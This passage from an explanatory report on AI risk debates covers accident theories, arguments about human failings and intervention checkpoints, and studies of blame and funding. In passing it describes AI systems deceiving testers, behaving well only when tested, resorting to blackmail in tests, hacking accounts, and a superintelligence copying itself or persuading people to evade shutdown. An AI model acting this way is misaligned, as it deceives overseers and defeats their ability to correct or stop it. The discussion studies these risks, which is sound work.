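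Perrow blamed two features of the plant. It was interactively complex, meaning that its parts could affect one another in ways nobody had planned. It was also tightly coupled, meaning that trouble spread from part to part before anyone could step in. A university is complex too, but a problem in one department seldom spreads quickly to another. Perrow thought serious accidents were "normal" in systems with both features, meaning that they were built into the system, even if they were rare.

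An AI laboratory that runs many automated agents has both features, because the agents share passwords, software and computers and act within seconds. Perrow's theory predicts that such a laboratory will sooner or later have an accident in which several minor faults combine, even if its staff are careful, and that extra safeguards will help less than they seem to. If three monitors each miss a dangerous action one time in a hundred, and their failures are independent, all three will miss it one time in a million. But if a shared fault disables all three one time in a thousand, the risk is about a thousand times higher.

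On this view, a careful firm may do only slightly better than a careless one. That counts against the causal claim if the claim is about negligence, but supports it if the claim is about the decision to run such systems at all. Perrow thought the deeper issue was who has the power to impose risks on others, and he wanted society to abandon nuclear power. The equivalent advice for an AI laboratory would be to keep systems separate, put delays between their actions, and not deploy systems that people can't slow down.

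Researchers at Berkeley disagreed with Perrow. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and found that organisations could run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents if they trained constantly and let junior staff halt an operation. Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, and mostly sided with Perrow. There is still no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, and analysts may be tempted to call a system tightly coupled once it has failed.

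Diane Vaughan describes a different process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in cold weather. Vaughan found from the records that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules. Many people had assumed that the managers broke the rules to keep to their schedule, and she had begun with a similar suspicion.

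Engineers had first seen hot gas damage a seal in 1981, and the design made no allowance for such damage. They investigated, found a margin of safety and approved the next flight. When the damage recurred, it was within what they had already accepted, and each successful flight made the next approval easier. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Pressure to keep flying influenced what seemed reasonable, and because the work was divided, few people saw the whole pattern. On the night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in the cold, but they could not prove their case to the standard NASA expected, and their managers overruled them.

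The same thing could happen in an AI laboratory without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose its policy is to delay a release if a model deceives testers in more than 1% of trials. A new model does so in 1.5%, and the team studies the cases, finds them harmless and grants an exception. The next model reaches 2.5%, which the team now treats as a known issue. A few releases later the figure is 6%, and the proper committee has reviewed every decision. Vaughan's theory predicts that after an accident investigators would find the warning in the laboratory's own files, with a reasonable-sounding explanation of why it was acceptable, whereas Perrow's predicts that they would find a combination of failures nobody had thought to look for.

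The two theories therefore imply different precautions. Fixed thresholds and reviewers from outside the company could interrupt the drift that Vaughan described, but they would do little about a combination of faults that no reviewer could foresee.

One objection to Vaughan is that she worked backwards from a disaster. Every laboratory accepts anomalies, and most turn out to be harmless. To know how dangerous the habit is, researchers would also have to count accepted anomalies in organisations that had no disaster. Her theory gained some support in 2003, when the shuttle Columbia was lost after NASA had grown used to foam striking the spacecraft during launch, but two accidents at one agency are a small sample.

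Perrow also objected that Vaughan's emphasis on culture let powerful people off too lightly, since managers had overruled engineers who wanted to delay the Challenger launch. Vaughan could answer that punishing those managers would have left their successors with the same schedule and files, as the later Columbia accident suggests.

Neither theory assumes that a machine has goals or rules it out. A seal erodes in the same way whether or not an engineer is watching, but a trained system that could tell a test from real use might behave well only in the test. If the tests then produced no warnings, the organisation would be in danger even if it never ignored one.

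### Institutions and the pace of change

Some scholars who emphasise institutions also take rapid progress in AI seriously. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet, and rejected treating it as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. Vertesi and colleagues cite them to support the view that superintelligence is a distraction.

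Their more recent position is harder to use in that way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announce a new research organisation, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They plan to measure whether AI is beginning to automate AI research. But they deny that capability alone sets the pace of transformation, because people and organisations take time to change. An AI system might discover a drug in a week, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They also ask which parts of drug testing regulators could safely speed up, and complain that people who defend existing institutions rarely ask this.

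They accuse some of the industry's strongest critics of sharing its main assumption, that capability decides the outcome. A chief executive who promises a century of progress in a few years and a campaigner who wants to stop that progress both assume this. Kapoor and colleagues want a range of defences that includes alignment but centres on resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. One reason is that they expect very capable models to remain widely available, so a careful developer who aligned its own model would not protect anyone from somebody else's. Unlike Vertesi and colleagues, they can therefore support technical safety work without thinking it sufficient.

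The bottleneck argument is stronger for benefits than for some harms. A drug has to pass through trials, doctors and insurers before it helps a patient, but a cyberattack can harm people who haven't adopted AI. Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. It is easy to check whether a computer break-in has worked, so AI's weakness at open-ended research is little protection against one. Hospitals and power companies would need defences in place before an attack, and would be slow to build them for the same institutional reasons that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

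## If every AI disaster needs a human failing, is human failing the core problem?

According to a popular argument, AI could not cause a catastrophe without familiar human failings, such as those of rushed engineers, credulous customers and slow regulators, so society should work on these failings and spend little on scenarios of machine takeover. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Argument from Human Frailty. They pieced it together from interviews, press statements and opinion articles, and they don't attribute the whole argument to any one critic.

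### The argument step by step

A frailty, in their sense, is any ordinary human limitation, such as slowness, forgetfulness, bias or selfishness. Organisations have frailties too.

Swoboda and colleagues distinguish failings in design, use and regulation, so they blame many people besides developers. The engineers of the late-braking car failed in design when they chose a score that left out safety. A taxi company that ran the car in thick fog, against the maker's advice, would fail in use. A licensing office that approved the car after watching it on an empty track would fail in regulation.

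It has five steps:

1. AI poses an existential risk only where there is some human failing.
2. If that is true, people can reduce the risk by reducing the failings that matter.
3. So people can reduce the risk in this way.
4. Society has good reasons to reduce those failings anyway, whatever AI turns out to do.
5. If steps 3 and 4 are true, there is little need to spend significant resources on scenarios in which very capable AI escapes control.

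The conclusion that there is little need for that spending is a strong form of the priority claim. It doesn't depend on the exclusive claim, because someone could accept that a machine's learned goal would cause the deaths and add that the machine would never have had that goal if people had been more careful.

The critics mostly support step 1 by pointing to dangers that don't require superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues cite the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who blames "the natural stupidity of believing the hype" about AI, and a RAND Corporation researcher who suggests that existing problems might slowly worsen into a disaster. Both dangers are plausible, and they show that human failings can cause great harm with ordinary AI. But they don't establish step 1, which is the claim that AI can't cause an existential catastrophe without such failings.

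Even if step 1 is true, a necessary condition is not always the best thing to work on. Every house fire needs oxygen, but fire brigades recommend smoke alarms because nobody can take the oxygen out of a house. Step 2 assumes that people can reduce the relevant failings enough to matter.

### A premise that is either trivial or doubtful

Swoboda and colleagues test step 1 with possible disasters in which nobody seems to have failed. In one, researchers who have never met make contributions that are each reasonable but dangerous in combination. In another, AI systems do much of the research, so people don't directly make some of the decisions that lead to disaster.

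A defender can reply that the researchers should have shared what they knew with each other, and that whoever handed the research to AI systems was careless. Swoboda and colleagues think these replies have merit. But a defender who answers every example this way makes step 1 true by definition. Anyone who traces the causes of a collapsed bridge or a contaminated medicine back far enough will find a decision that somebody could have made differently. The premise then applies equally to every technology, and it doesn't help an inspector decide what to look for in an AI laboratory.

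The defender can avoid this by defining a failing, for example as a decision that a competent person should have recognised as wrong at the time. An inspector could apply that definition, but it might make step 1 false. A developer that tested its system with the best methods available and found nothing wrong has not failed in this sense, even if the system later does harm. Perrow's theory of normal accidents also predicts disasters in organisations whose staff are careful.

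A more modest claim might still be true, namely that most AI disasters will involve a danger someone in the organisation had already reported, as engineers had reported the damaged seals before the Challenger launch. Investigators could check this against the records, and if they confirmed it, it would be a strong reason to protect employees who raise concerns. It would not support step 5, however, because the disasters without a warning might include the worst ones.

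### Finding out which failings matter

Swoboda and colleagues also argue that studying human failings may require studying dangerous AI. In the 1840s, doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic went straight from dissecting corpses to delivering babies, and many of the mothers died of fever. A programme to make those doctors more conscientious would probably not have led them to disinfect their hands, since nobody knew this mattered. Ignaz Semmelweis worked it out by investigating the deaths. Once he had the doctors wash in a chlorine solution, far fewer women died.

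Likewise, Anthropic found the gap in its safety training by investigating why Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests. Advice to "be more careful" would not have been enough. Technical research of this kind is part of reducing human failings, not a separate project that competes for money, as step 5 assumes.

People usually learn from accidents which mistakes matter. Swoboda and colleagues warn that if a superintelligent AI posed an existential risk, humanity would probably have only one chance to respond correctly. Developers would still learn something from accidents with weaker systems, though less if stronger systems failed in new ways.

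Another objection is that people may be too flawed for the remedy to work. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun, two of the most eminent researchers in the field, disagree so widely about the danger that at least one of them must be badly wrong. Swoboda and colleagues ask how confident anyone should then be that humanity will identify and manage the risks. The argument blames AI disasters on human failings such as haste and self-deception, but the more prone people are to these failings, the less sensible it is to rely on their improving.

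Changing the machine can also protect people from human failings, as seat belts do when drivers make mistakes. An AI system that reliably stopped when told to would give some protection against a reckless user.

Defenders can fairly answer that rules and institutions also work without making anyone wiser. Checklists, licences and accident investigations made airlines much safer, although pilots remained as fallible as before. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the Delphi study of 272 experts, reports what the experts expect if governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks. They expected less severe harm with such efforts, but still put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities by 2030 above 10%, and the chance for each of the 24 risks in the survey above 5%.

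These are judgements rather than measurements, and "catastrophe" could mean $100 billion in damage, far short of extinction. The experts did not estimate what a much more ambitious programme might achieve, but their answers count against the idea that ordinary good management would be enough.

### "Don't build one"

A related argument is that people will have many opportunities to prevent a disaster. In *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker imagines a malevolent, all-powerful computer that nobody can tamper with, and offers a simple remedy, "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues treat this as the shortest version of what they call the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument.

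Blake Richards and three co-authors gave a longer version in the magazine *Noema* in 2023. They argued that a superintelligent AI would protect humanity because it would need people to supply its electricity and computer chips, much as people have reason to protect the plants that produce their oxygen. It could do without people only in a fully automated economy, and society could stop at many points before building one. Governments could also refuse to put AI in charge of weapons of mass destruction.

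Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, expected people to step in at a later stage. In 2016 he suggested that people would notice an AI wiping them out and turn the computers off. By 2023 he was calling AI an existential risk, although he worried mainly about people misusing it.

*AI Survival Stories* (2025) divides the case for existential risk into two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Following Pinker's advice would make the first premise false. Schmidt's question challenges the second, because it presupposes that a powerful system exists and that people can still stop it.

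Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing. A superintelligent system could earn money on financial markets, persuade people to help it, and break into weapons facilities that nobody had given it access to. It could copy itself to other computers before anyone tried to turn it off, or become so embedded in power grids and banks that turning it off would itself be a disaster. Depending on people would not make it obedient either, just as a landlord depends on tenants for rent without letting them run the building.

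Much of this follows from the definition of superintelligence. An intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain could, almost by definition, defeat a plan that people had thought of. Schmidt's reply is much stronger for a system that still makes obvious mistakes and runs in one data centre, which its operators can disconnect. The later checkpoints would probably weaken gradually as systems improved, so people might keep relying on a checkpoint that had already stopped working.

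The argument is strongest before anyone has built a dangerous system, because a system that doesn't exist can't resist. People who fear misaligned AI often give the same advice as Pinker. Swoboda and colleagues observe that the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training was an attempt to use a checkpoint.

For the early checkpoint to work, people have to recognise that they are about to build something dangerous and agree to stop. The danger is hard to recognise because AI models have gained abilities that their developers did not predict, and tools for explaining a model's inner workings can give convincing but wrong explanations. Agreeing to stop is hard because competitors have reasons to play down the risk. No leading laboratory joined the pause proposed in a 2023 open letter, and Swoboda and colleagues infer that the companies would be no more responsible when the stakes were highest.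 That inference is a little hasty, since the letter had no legal force and a law with inspections and penalties might have had a different result.

Pinker's remedy, "Don't build one," also requires everyone who could build one to hold back. If there were ten such developers and each had an independent 90% chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.9^10, or about 35%. The remedy is simple for one developer, but ten would need a treaty or some other way of binding them all.

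The argument's formal conclusion is only that humans have the *ability* to prevent a disaster. They might not use it, just as a smoker may be able to quit for forty years and never do so. Whether people would use that ability depends on the same failings that the Argument from Human Frailty describes. The two arguments therefore don't combine well, because this one relies on people to notice and stop a danger that the other attributes to their carelessness and short-sightedness.

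### Dividing a disaster between two causes

When a human failing and a fault in a machine both contribute to a disaster, it can be hard to work out which contributed more. In the invented example in the table, the chance that an AI project ends in disaster depends on whether the developer is reckless and whether the training is faulty, meaning that it teaches the system something nobody intended.

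| | Sound training | Faulty training |
|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 1% | 2% |
| Reckless developer | 3% | 10% |

Suppose the project has both problems, so the risk is 10%. Making the developer careful would reduce the risk to 2%, a cut of 80%, while correcting the training instead would reduce it to 3%, a cut of 70%. A critic of developers could truthfully attribute 80% of the risk to recklessness, and an alignment researcher could attribute 70% to faulty training. The shares add up to 150% because most of the risk requires both causes, so removing either one eliminates that part.

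The shares can be made to add up. The risk is 1% with neither problem, so the two problems together add nine percentage points. Recklessness alone adds two points and faulty training alone adds one. The remaining six appear only when the problems occur together. Dividing those six evenly gives recklessness five of the nine points and faulty training four. But the even division is a convention, and nothing about the project makes it the correct one.

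The result also depends on what counts as a human failing. If faulty training counts as a design failing, as in the trivial version of step 1, then human failings account for all nine points. But the four risks in the table and the effect of each remedy stay the same.

Neither calculation shows which problem to tackle first, because neither includes the cost. If correcting the training costs $100 million and removes seven points of risk, while making the developer careful costs $400 million and removes eight, it makes sense to start with the training. After that, making the developer careful would remove only two more points. If the prices were reversed, it would make sense to start with the developer.

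Critics of developers can reasonably reply that recklessness causes faulty training. Suppose half of reckless developers train their systems badly, compared with one in five careful developers. The average risk is then 6.5% for a reckless developer and 1.2% for a careful one, so making a reckless developer careful cuts the risk by about 82%. Correcting the faulty training but leaving the developer reckless in other ways cuts the risk to 3%, a reduction of about 54%. If real developers behave like this, the priority claim becomes more convincing. But finding out would require evidence about how often careful and careless firms produce faulty systems, and we can't get that evidence from an argument about necessary conditions.

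### What the MIT AI Risk Repository can show

The MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts published AI risks by whether humans or AI systems cause them, might seem to offer such evidence. For its March 2026 version, Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents, and 1,480 of the risks had enough detail to code by cause. Of these, the coders attributed 42% to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to "other" (percentages are rounded).

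"Other" includes harm from interactions between people and AI systems, and cases where the cause is unclear, so a risk like the one in the invented example could belong there. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the division between humans and AI simplifies reality, and that the documents they collected rarely explained how the two interact.

The figures reflect how authors describe risks, not how likely or severe the risks are, so a plagiarism risk could count as much as a pandemic risk. They also change with the choice of documents. The gap between AI systems and humans was 17 percentage points in the repository's first version and is now four. It most likely shrank because the researchers added documents, since there is no reason to think the real causes of AI risk changed so much in less than two years.

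News coverage nevertheless treated the first figures as settling what was to blame. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* summed them up as "it's the machine's fault".

A more detailed breakdown in the first version suggests how authors can attribute a developer's mistakes to the machine. Slattery and colleagues classified each risk by who caused it, whether the result was intended, and whether the risk arose before or after release. The most common combination, at 18%, was unintended harm by an AI system after release, followed by deliberate harm by people after release, at 17%. Unintended harm from human decisions before release, which would include a careless developer's mistakes, made up less than 2%. Many authors probably describe such a mistake by its later effect, a misbehaving system.

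The same labels applied to real events give a more lopsided result. On the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, an automatic classification attributes 699 incidents (about 71%) to AI systems, 281 to humans and only 8 to anything else, including mixed or unclear causes. The labels reflect what the reports present as the main cause. Someone labelling the Uber crash would have blamed the car's vision system based on the first commentary, but the engineers who switched off the brake based on the investigators' findings.

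Checking the classifier does not remove this problem. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts read reports of ten incidents, settled their disagreements, and compared their answers with those of eight language models. On the causal questions, every model matched the experts' final answers more closely than the experts had initially matched each other. That is encouraging, although ten incidents is a very small sample. But the experts had to use only what the reports contained, so the test shows whether a model reads a report as an expert would, and a report can be wrong about the cause.

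The repository is more useful for finding risks that people have neglected. Dangers from several AI systems interacting appear in only 7% of the documents, though these are among the cases where it would be hardest to find one person who had failed. The average document covers eight of the repository's 24 kinds of risk, so a company that relied on a single document would probably miss most of them.

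Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could use training requirements for risks caused by humans and technical standards for those caused by AI systems. This assumes that a remedy has to match its cause, but seat belts are a technical remedy that reduces injuries from driver error. They give developers better advice when they point out that many "AI risks" require people to act during design, development or governance.

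Another database, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations*, separates remedies from causes. It lists more than 2,200 proposed measures from 47 frameworks and records who would carry out each one, at what stage, and against which risk. A regulator could use it to find technical measures against human carelessness, or management rules that make faulty training less likely. It has no category for cost, so the regulator would still have to find out which measures reduce the most risk for the money.

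## Does talk of dangerous machines distract from present harms or shield developers from blame?

Many critics think warnings about machine takeover are themselves harmful. One complaint is that the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as reproducing bias or creating deepfakes. Another is that the warnings shield developers, because a machine that seems to act on its own also seems to deserve the blame.

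In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to their editorial. Whether the editors were right depends on whose attention is at stake. A voter can worry about both extinction and deepfakes, but a foundation with money for only one more grant has to choose. The claim that one concern distracts from the other therefore needs to be tested separately for public concern, news coverage, research money and legislation.

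### The formal version

Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the distraction argument from press articles. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation.
- It leads AI companies to steer public debate towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to write laws for future systems.

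The second premise is that these effects, if real, distract from present harms. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would draw attention away from anything else.

Swoboda and colleagues find the causal step especially weak. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives also dominated policy debates in the tobacco and energy industries, usually by playing risks down. Swoboda and colleagues also see little evidence that AI companies prefer to talk about the future rather than present problems. For example, when Google's image generator produced biased pictures in early 2024, the chief executive called them unacceptable and took the feature offline.

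They also doubt the second premise, because worry about one danger can draw attention to others. They concede that some distraction is possible. For example, cleaning biased material out of training data may do little to reduce existential risk, so a developer might have to choose which problem to work on.

Their examples are few and mostly from 2023 and 2024. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter. They show that critics have not proved the argument, but they do not show that it is false.

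### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the best direct test, a set of three online experiments run between February and June 2024 with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons. Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI's existential risks. Others read about its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not tone.

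Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various harms and, in the later experiments, how likely the harms were and how much they would matter. The table shows how the existential-risk headlines changed the ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after correcting for multiple hypothesis tests.

| Rating | Scale | First test | Repeat in June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
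| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines distracted people, the numbers in the last three rows should be negative. The only negative number, −0.42, narrowly missed significance after the correction (p = 0.051) and did not recur in the larger repeat. A simple average of the two tests gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale, which would matter little even if real. In every group, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

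These results contradict the claim that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms, at least in the short run, but they are weaker evidence about the effects of years of exposure. To test longer exposure, researchers could pay randomly chosen people to read a newsletter about existential risk for a year and compare them with people who read one on another subject. They should also ask participants to divide a fixed budget among harms, because separate rating scales allow people to give every harm a high score.

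Campaigners who lead with extinction may win less support than those who lead with jobs, even if their warnings don't reduce anyone's concern about other harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. They also argue that campaigns centred on existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement.

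Survey experiments can't show what lobbyists tell senators or how foundations divide their budgets, so they don't test the safety decoy that Vertesi and colleagues describe, which is a claim about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people treat AI systems as humanlike, likewise concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens in institutions.

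### News coverage

Critics who say that existential risk crowds other harms out of the news could mean that those harms get a smaller share of coverage or that they get fewer articles. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles about AI harms in one year, 10 of them about existential risk, and 200 the next year, 60 of them about existential risk. The share about other harms falls from 90% to 70%, but the number of articles about them rises from 90 to 140.

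Swoboda and colleagues cite Google search data showing that interest in AI ethics and related harms grew or held steady as existential risk became prominent. This is mild evidence that talk of existential risk does not distract from present harms. But the complaint is about what editors print, which search data does not measure, and ChatGPT may have raised interest in every AI subject.

The claim about news coverage is therefore untested. Researchers could test it by counting articles on bias, privacy and deepfakes before and after a burst of news about existential risk, such as the coverage of the statement on extinction that leading scientists and executives signed in May 2023. If the burst displaced other stories, coverage of present harms should have fallen most at the outlets that covered the statement most.

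### Research money

The critics' best evidence is about funding. AlgorithmWatch, a European research and advocacy group, says it takes long-term risks seriously but thinks the movements most concerned with them receive "outsized resources". Müller and Spielkamp write in the group's position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research "focused on alignment".

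That description is too narrow, because the $336 million is the foundation's total for all AI safety grants since 2017, about 12% of its giving, and includes general support for organisations that do forecasting and other work. The figure is also out of date. The foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, gave about $400 million in 2025 alone and may give $1 billion in 2026, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for people seeking or giving grants. Such estimates depend heavily on which grants are counted, as Transformer's much lower figure of $205 million since January 2024 shows. Still, Müller and Spielkamp probably understated the scale of the funding.

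The funders in the bulletin gave about $550 million in 2025, with some double counting. In October that year, ten foundations, including Ford and Mozilla, pledged $500 million over five years, an average of $100 million a year, to give people a stake in the future of AI (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The comparison leaves out governments, universities and other donors, but it supports the critics' view that philanthropic money is lopsided.

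Coefficient Giving's funding of AI safety doesn't show that AI safety took money from work on present harms. AI safety is one of a dozen causes Coefficient Giving supports, so the money might otherwise have gone to something unrelated to AI.

Müller and Spielkamp give a reason to expect longtermist donors to divert money from present harms. Suppose a donor counts a trillion future people and believes that a grant would reduce the risk of extinction by one in a million. The donor would calculate that the grant saves a million lives on average, which hardly any project on biased hiring software could match. Müller and Spielkamp object that such probabilities are personal judgements rather than measured frequencies. But this diversion arises only among donors who reason this way, and a person can fear that AI will kill people alive today without counting future generations.

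The paper's evidence about companies is weaker. Müller and Spielkamp infer from job advertisements at Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2025 that existential-risk research receives a substantial part of alignment funding. They cite a few listings, give no totals, and describe their inspection as qualitative. Job advertisements are a poor guide to a company's budget because they show only which posts it wanted to fill that month.

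Some critics also argue that existential risk is a convenient worry for companies, because profits continue if AI stays under control and no longer matter if it escapes. However, some people who fear extinction want measures that would cost companies money now. Jaan Tallinn, who pays for one of the larger safety funds, supports speed limits on AI development, liability laws and compulsory labels, according to the bulletin.

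No one has tested whether existential-risk funding diverts money or researchers from present harms. The collapse of FTX in November 2022 suddenly removed a large safety funder, but its effects are hard to isolate because ChatGPT appeared the same month and also changed many people's plans. A better study would compare researchers who narrowly won a safety grant with those who narrowly missed one, and count how much each group later published on bias or privacy. A study of donors would have to compare what the same foundations gave before and after they took up existential risk.

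### Legislation

Müller and Spielkamp's main example of political influence is an Open Philanthropy fellowship programme that placed Max Katz in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. The placement is good evidence of access, but it doesn't show that Katz changed any decision.

The record that Swoboda and colleagues describe conflicts with the strong version of the claim, that lawmakers neglect present harms because they are thinking about extinction. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one about catastrophic risk, partly because it overlooked smaller, specialised models. The 2023 British summit did concentrate on existential risk, but Swoboda and colleagues think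 this is natural for an international meeting, just as climate summits prioritise global warming over habitat loss and air pollution.

A weaker version of the distraction claim could still be true. Lawmakers have limited time, and they might have passed stronger privacy laws if they had never heard of superintelligence. Nobody has tested this, but researchers could offer briefings on existential risk to a random selection of state legislators, then compare how many bills on present harms those legislators and the others sponsored over the next two years.

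### Does calling AI an agent excuse its developers?

If talk of dangerous machines shields developers, describing an AI system as an agent should reduce the responsibility people assign to whoever made it. In 2018 Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy*, a portrait produced with AI, for $432,500 and told the public that an algorithm had created it. In an early test of the effect, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, 2020) described a similar case to participants, presenting the AI either as an artist's tool or as an artist in its own right.

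The agent description raised the AI's responsibility and lowered the artist's, but it also raised that of the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. When participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the people involved, the technologist's share grew too.

This looks like the opposite of shielding developers from blame, but the roles in the experiment don't match those at an AI company. The technologist wrote the learning algorithm, while the artist trained it on pictures and produced the work. A company like OpenAI does the technologist's job and much of the artist's, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the company's responsibility would rise or fall.

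Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closer to supporting the worry that describing machines as agents shields developers from blame. They told 122 students about "Dr. A.I.", a chatbot whose medical advice put several people in hospital and killed one. In one version the chatbot "made an error", and in the other a dangerous recommendation "was generated by" it. Petersen and Almor report that students assigned the company less responsibility when the chatbot "made an error", especially if they had more experience of AI.

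The evidence for that is weak. On a 100-point scale, the company's average was 72 with the agent wording and 69 with the tool wording, a small difference in the opposite direction to the claimed effect. The reported effect appears only in a regression that accounts for experience. In that regression, the effect of wording and its interaction with experience have opposite signs, which would normally mean that the effect shrinks or reverses as experience grows. Both versions also ended with families preparing to sue the company, which may have prompted participants in both groups to blame it.

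More recent studies vary what the AI does rather than the words used to describe it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told participants about an AI that hacked bank accounts. When the user had ordered the hacking, participants rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, the user's blame fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74.

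Another experiment added a developer, which had ignored a worrying security test in the first story and skipped testing in the second. Participants rated the developer's causal role at about 80 out of 100 in both. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's ratings but hardly changed the AI's. So when an AI chose its own harmful method, participants seem to have blamed its user less, but not its developer. However, the developer behaved differently in the two stories, and participants rated each party on a separate scale, so they could blame one more without blaming another less.

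Talk of dangerous machines does shield developers from blame in a court that divides damages. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 mock jurors to divide 100% of the fault for an accident among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI, and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They then explained to the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

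Three jurors had each assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One then moved the AI's entire share to the company, raising it to 55%. Another cut the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25%. In 73% of the verdicts that had blamed the AI, some of its share moved to the victim or user, partly because some jurors scaled up everyone else's share in proportion. After allowing for this, Nguyen and colleagues still found a shift towards victims or users in 27% of those verdicts.

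Blaming a machine can leave a company with less fault than it would have if it were held responsible for everything its system did. The study does not show that talk of agents causes this. Jurors who saw everyday AI systems as more humanlike were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI, and no comparison group divided the fault among the three legal persons from the start.

The claim that describing AI as an agent shields developers from blame remains unsettled, with only one weak result in its favour. A large experiment could settle it by taking real reports, such as those that called OpenAI's agents "rogue", and changing only the wording. Participants would divide a fixed amount of blame among several parties, including the developer, and some participants would not have the option of blaming the AI.

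Liability law could also make it matter less whether people blame the machine or the company. When American courts hold an employer liable for an employee's actions, they add the employee's fault to the employer's. In a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues describe, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The combined 64% passed the state's 60% threshold, so the victim could collect the full damages from the employer. If courts treated an AI system like an employee, any fault that jurors assigned to the machine would add to the liability of the company that deployed it.

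## Do profit and competition make AI developers less safe?

If a company had to pay for any fault jurors assigned to its AI system, it would have more to lose from an accident. A hypothetical game shows why the size of that loss matters when a developer has a rival. Two firms race to build the same AI system, and each can test its system carefully or hurry. The winner gains 100 and the loser gets nothing, but if the system causes a disaster, neither firm gets the prize and both lose 100. The risk of disaster is 2% if both are careful, 10% if one hurries and 20% if both do. If both firms make the same choice, each wins half the time, but a hurrying firm beats a careful one 80% of the time.

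If both are careful, each firm has a 49% chance of winning the prize (half of 98%) and a 2% chance of losing 100, so its average payoff is 49 − 2 = 47. The table gives the averages for every combination, first for a disaster that costs each firm 100 and then for one that costs each 1,000.

| Choices | Risk of disaster | Average payoff if a disaster costs 100 | Average payoff if a disaster costs 1,000 |
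|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 2% | 47 each | 29 each |
| One hurries | 10% | 62 for the hurrying firm, 8 for the careful one | −28 for the hurrying firm, −82 for the careful one |
| Both hurry | 20% | 20 each | −160 each |

At a cost of 100, hurrying is the better choice whatever the rival does. A firm that hurries gets 62 rather than 47 against a careful rival, and 20 rather than 8 against a hurrying one. Both firms therefore hurry and get 20 each, although each would get 47 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Neither firm can escape it alone, which fits Blix and Glimmer's picture of capital as a process nobody steers. Following Leo XIV's call to "disarm" the competition would require both firms to agree.

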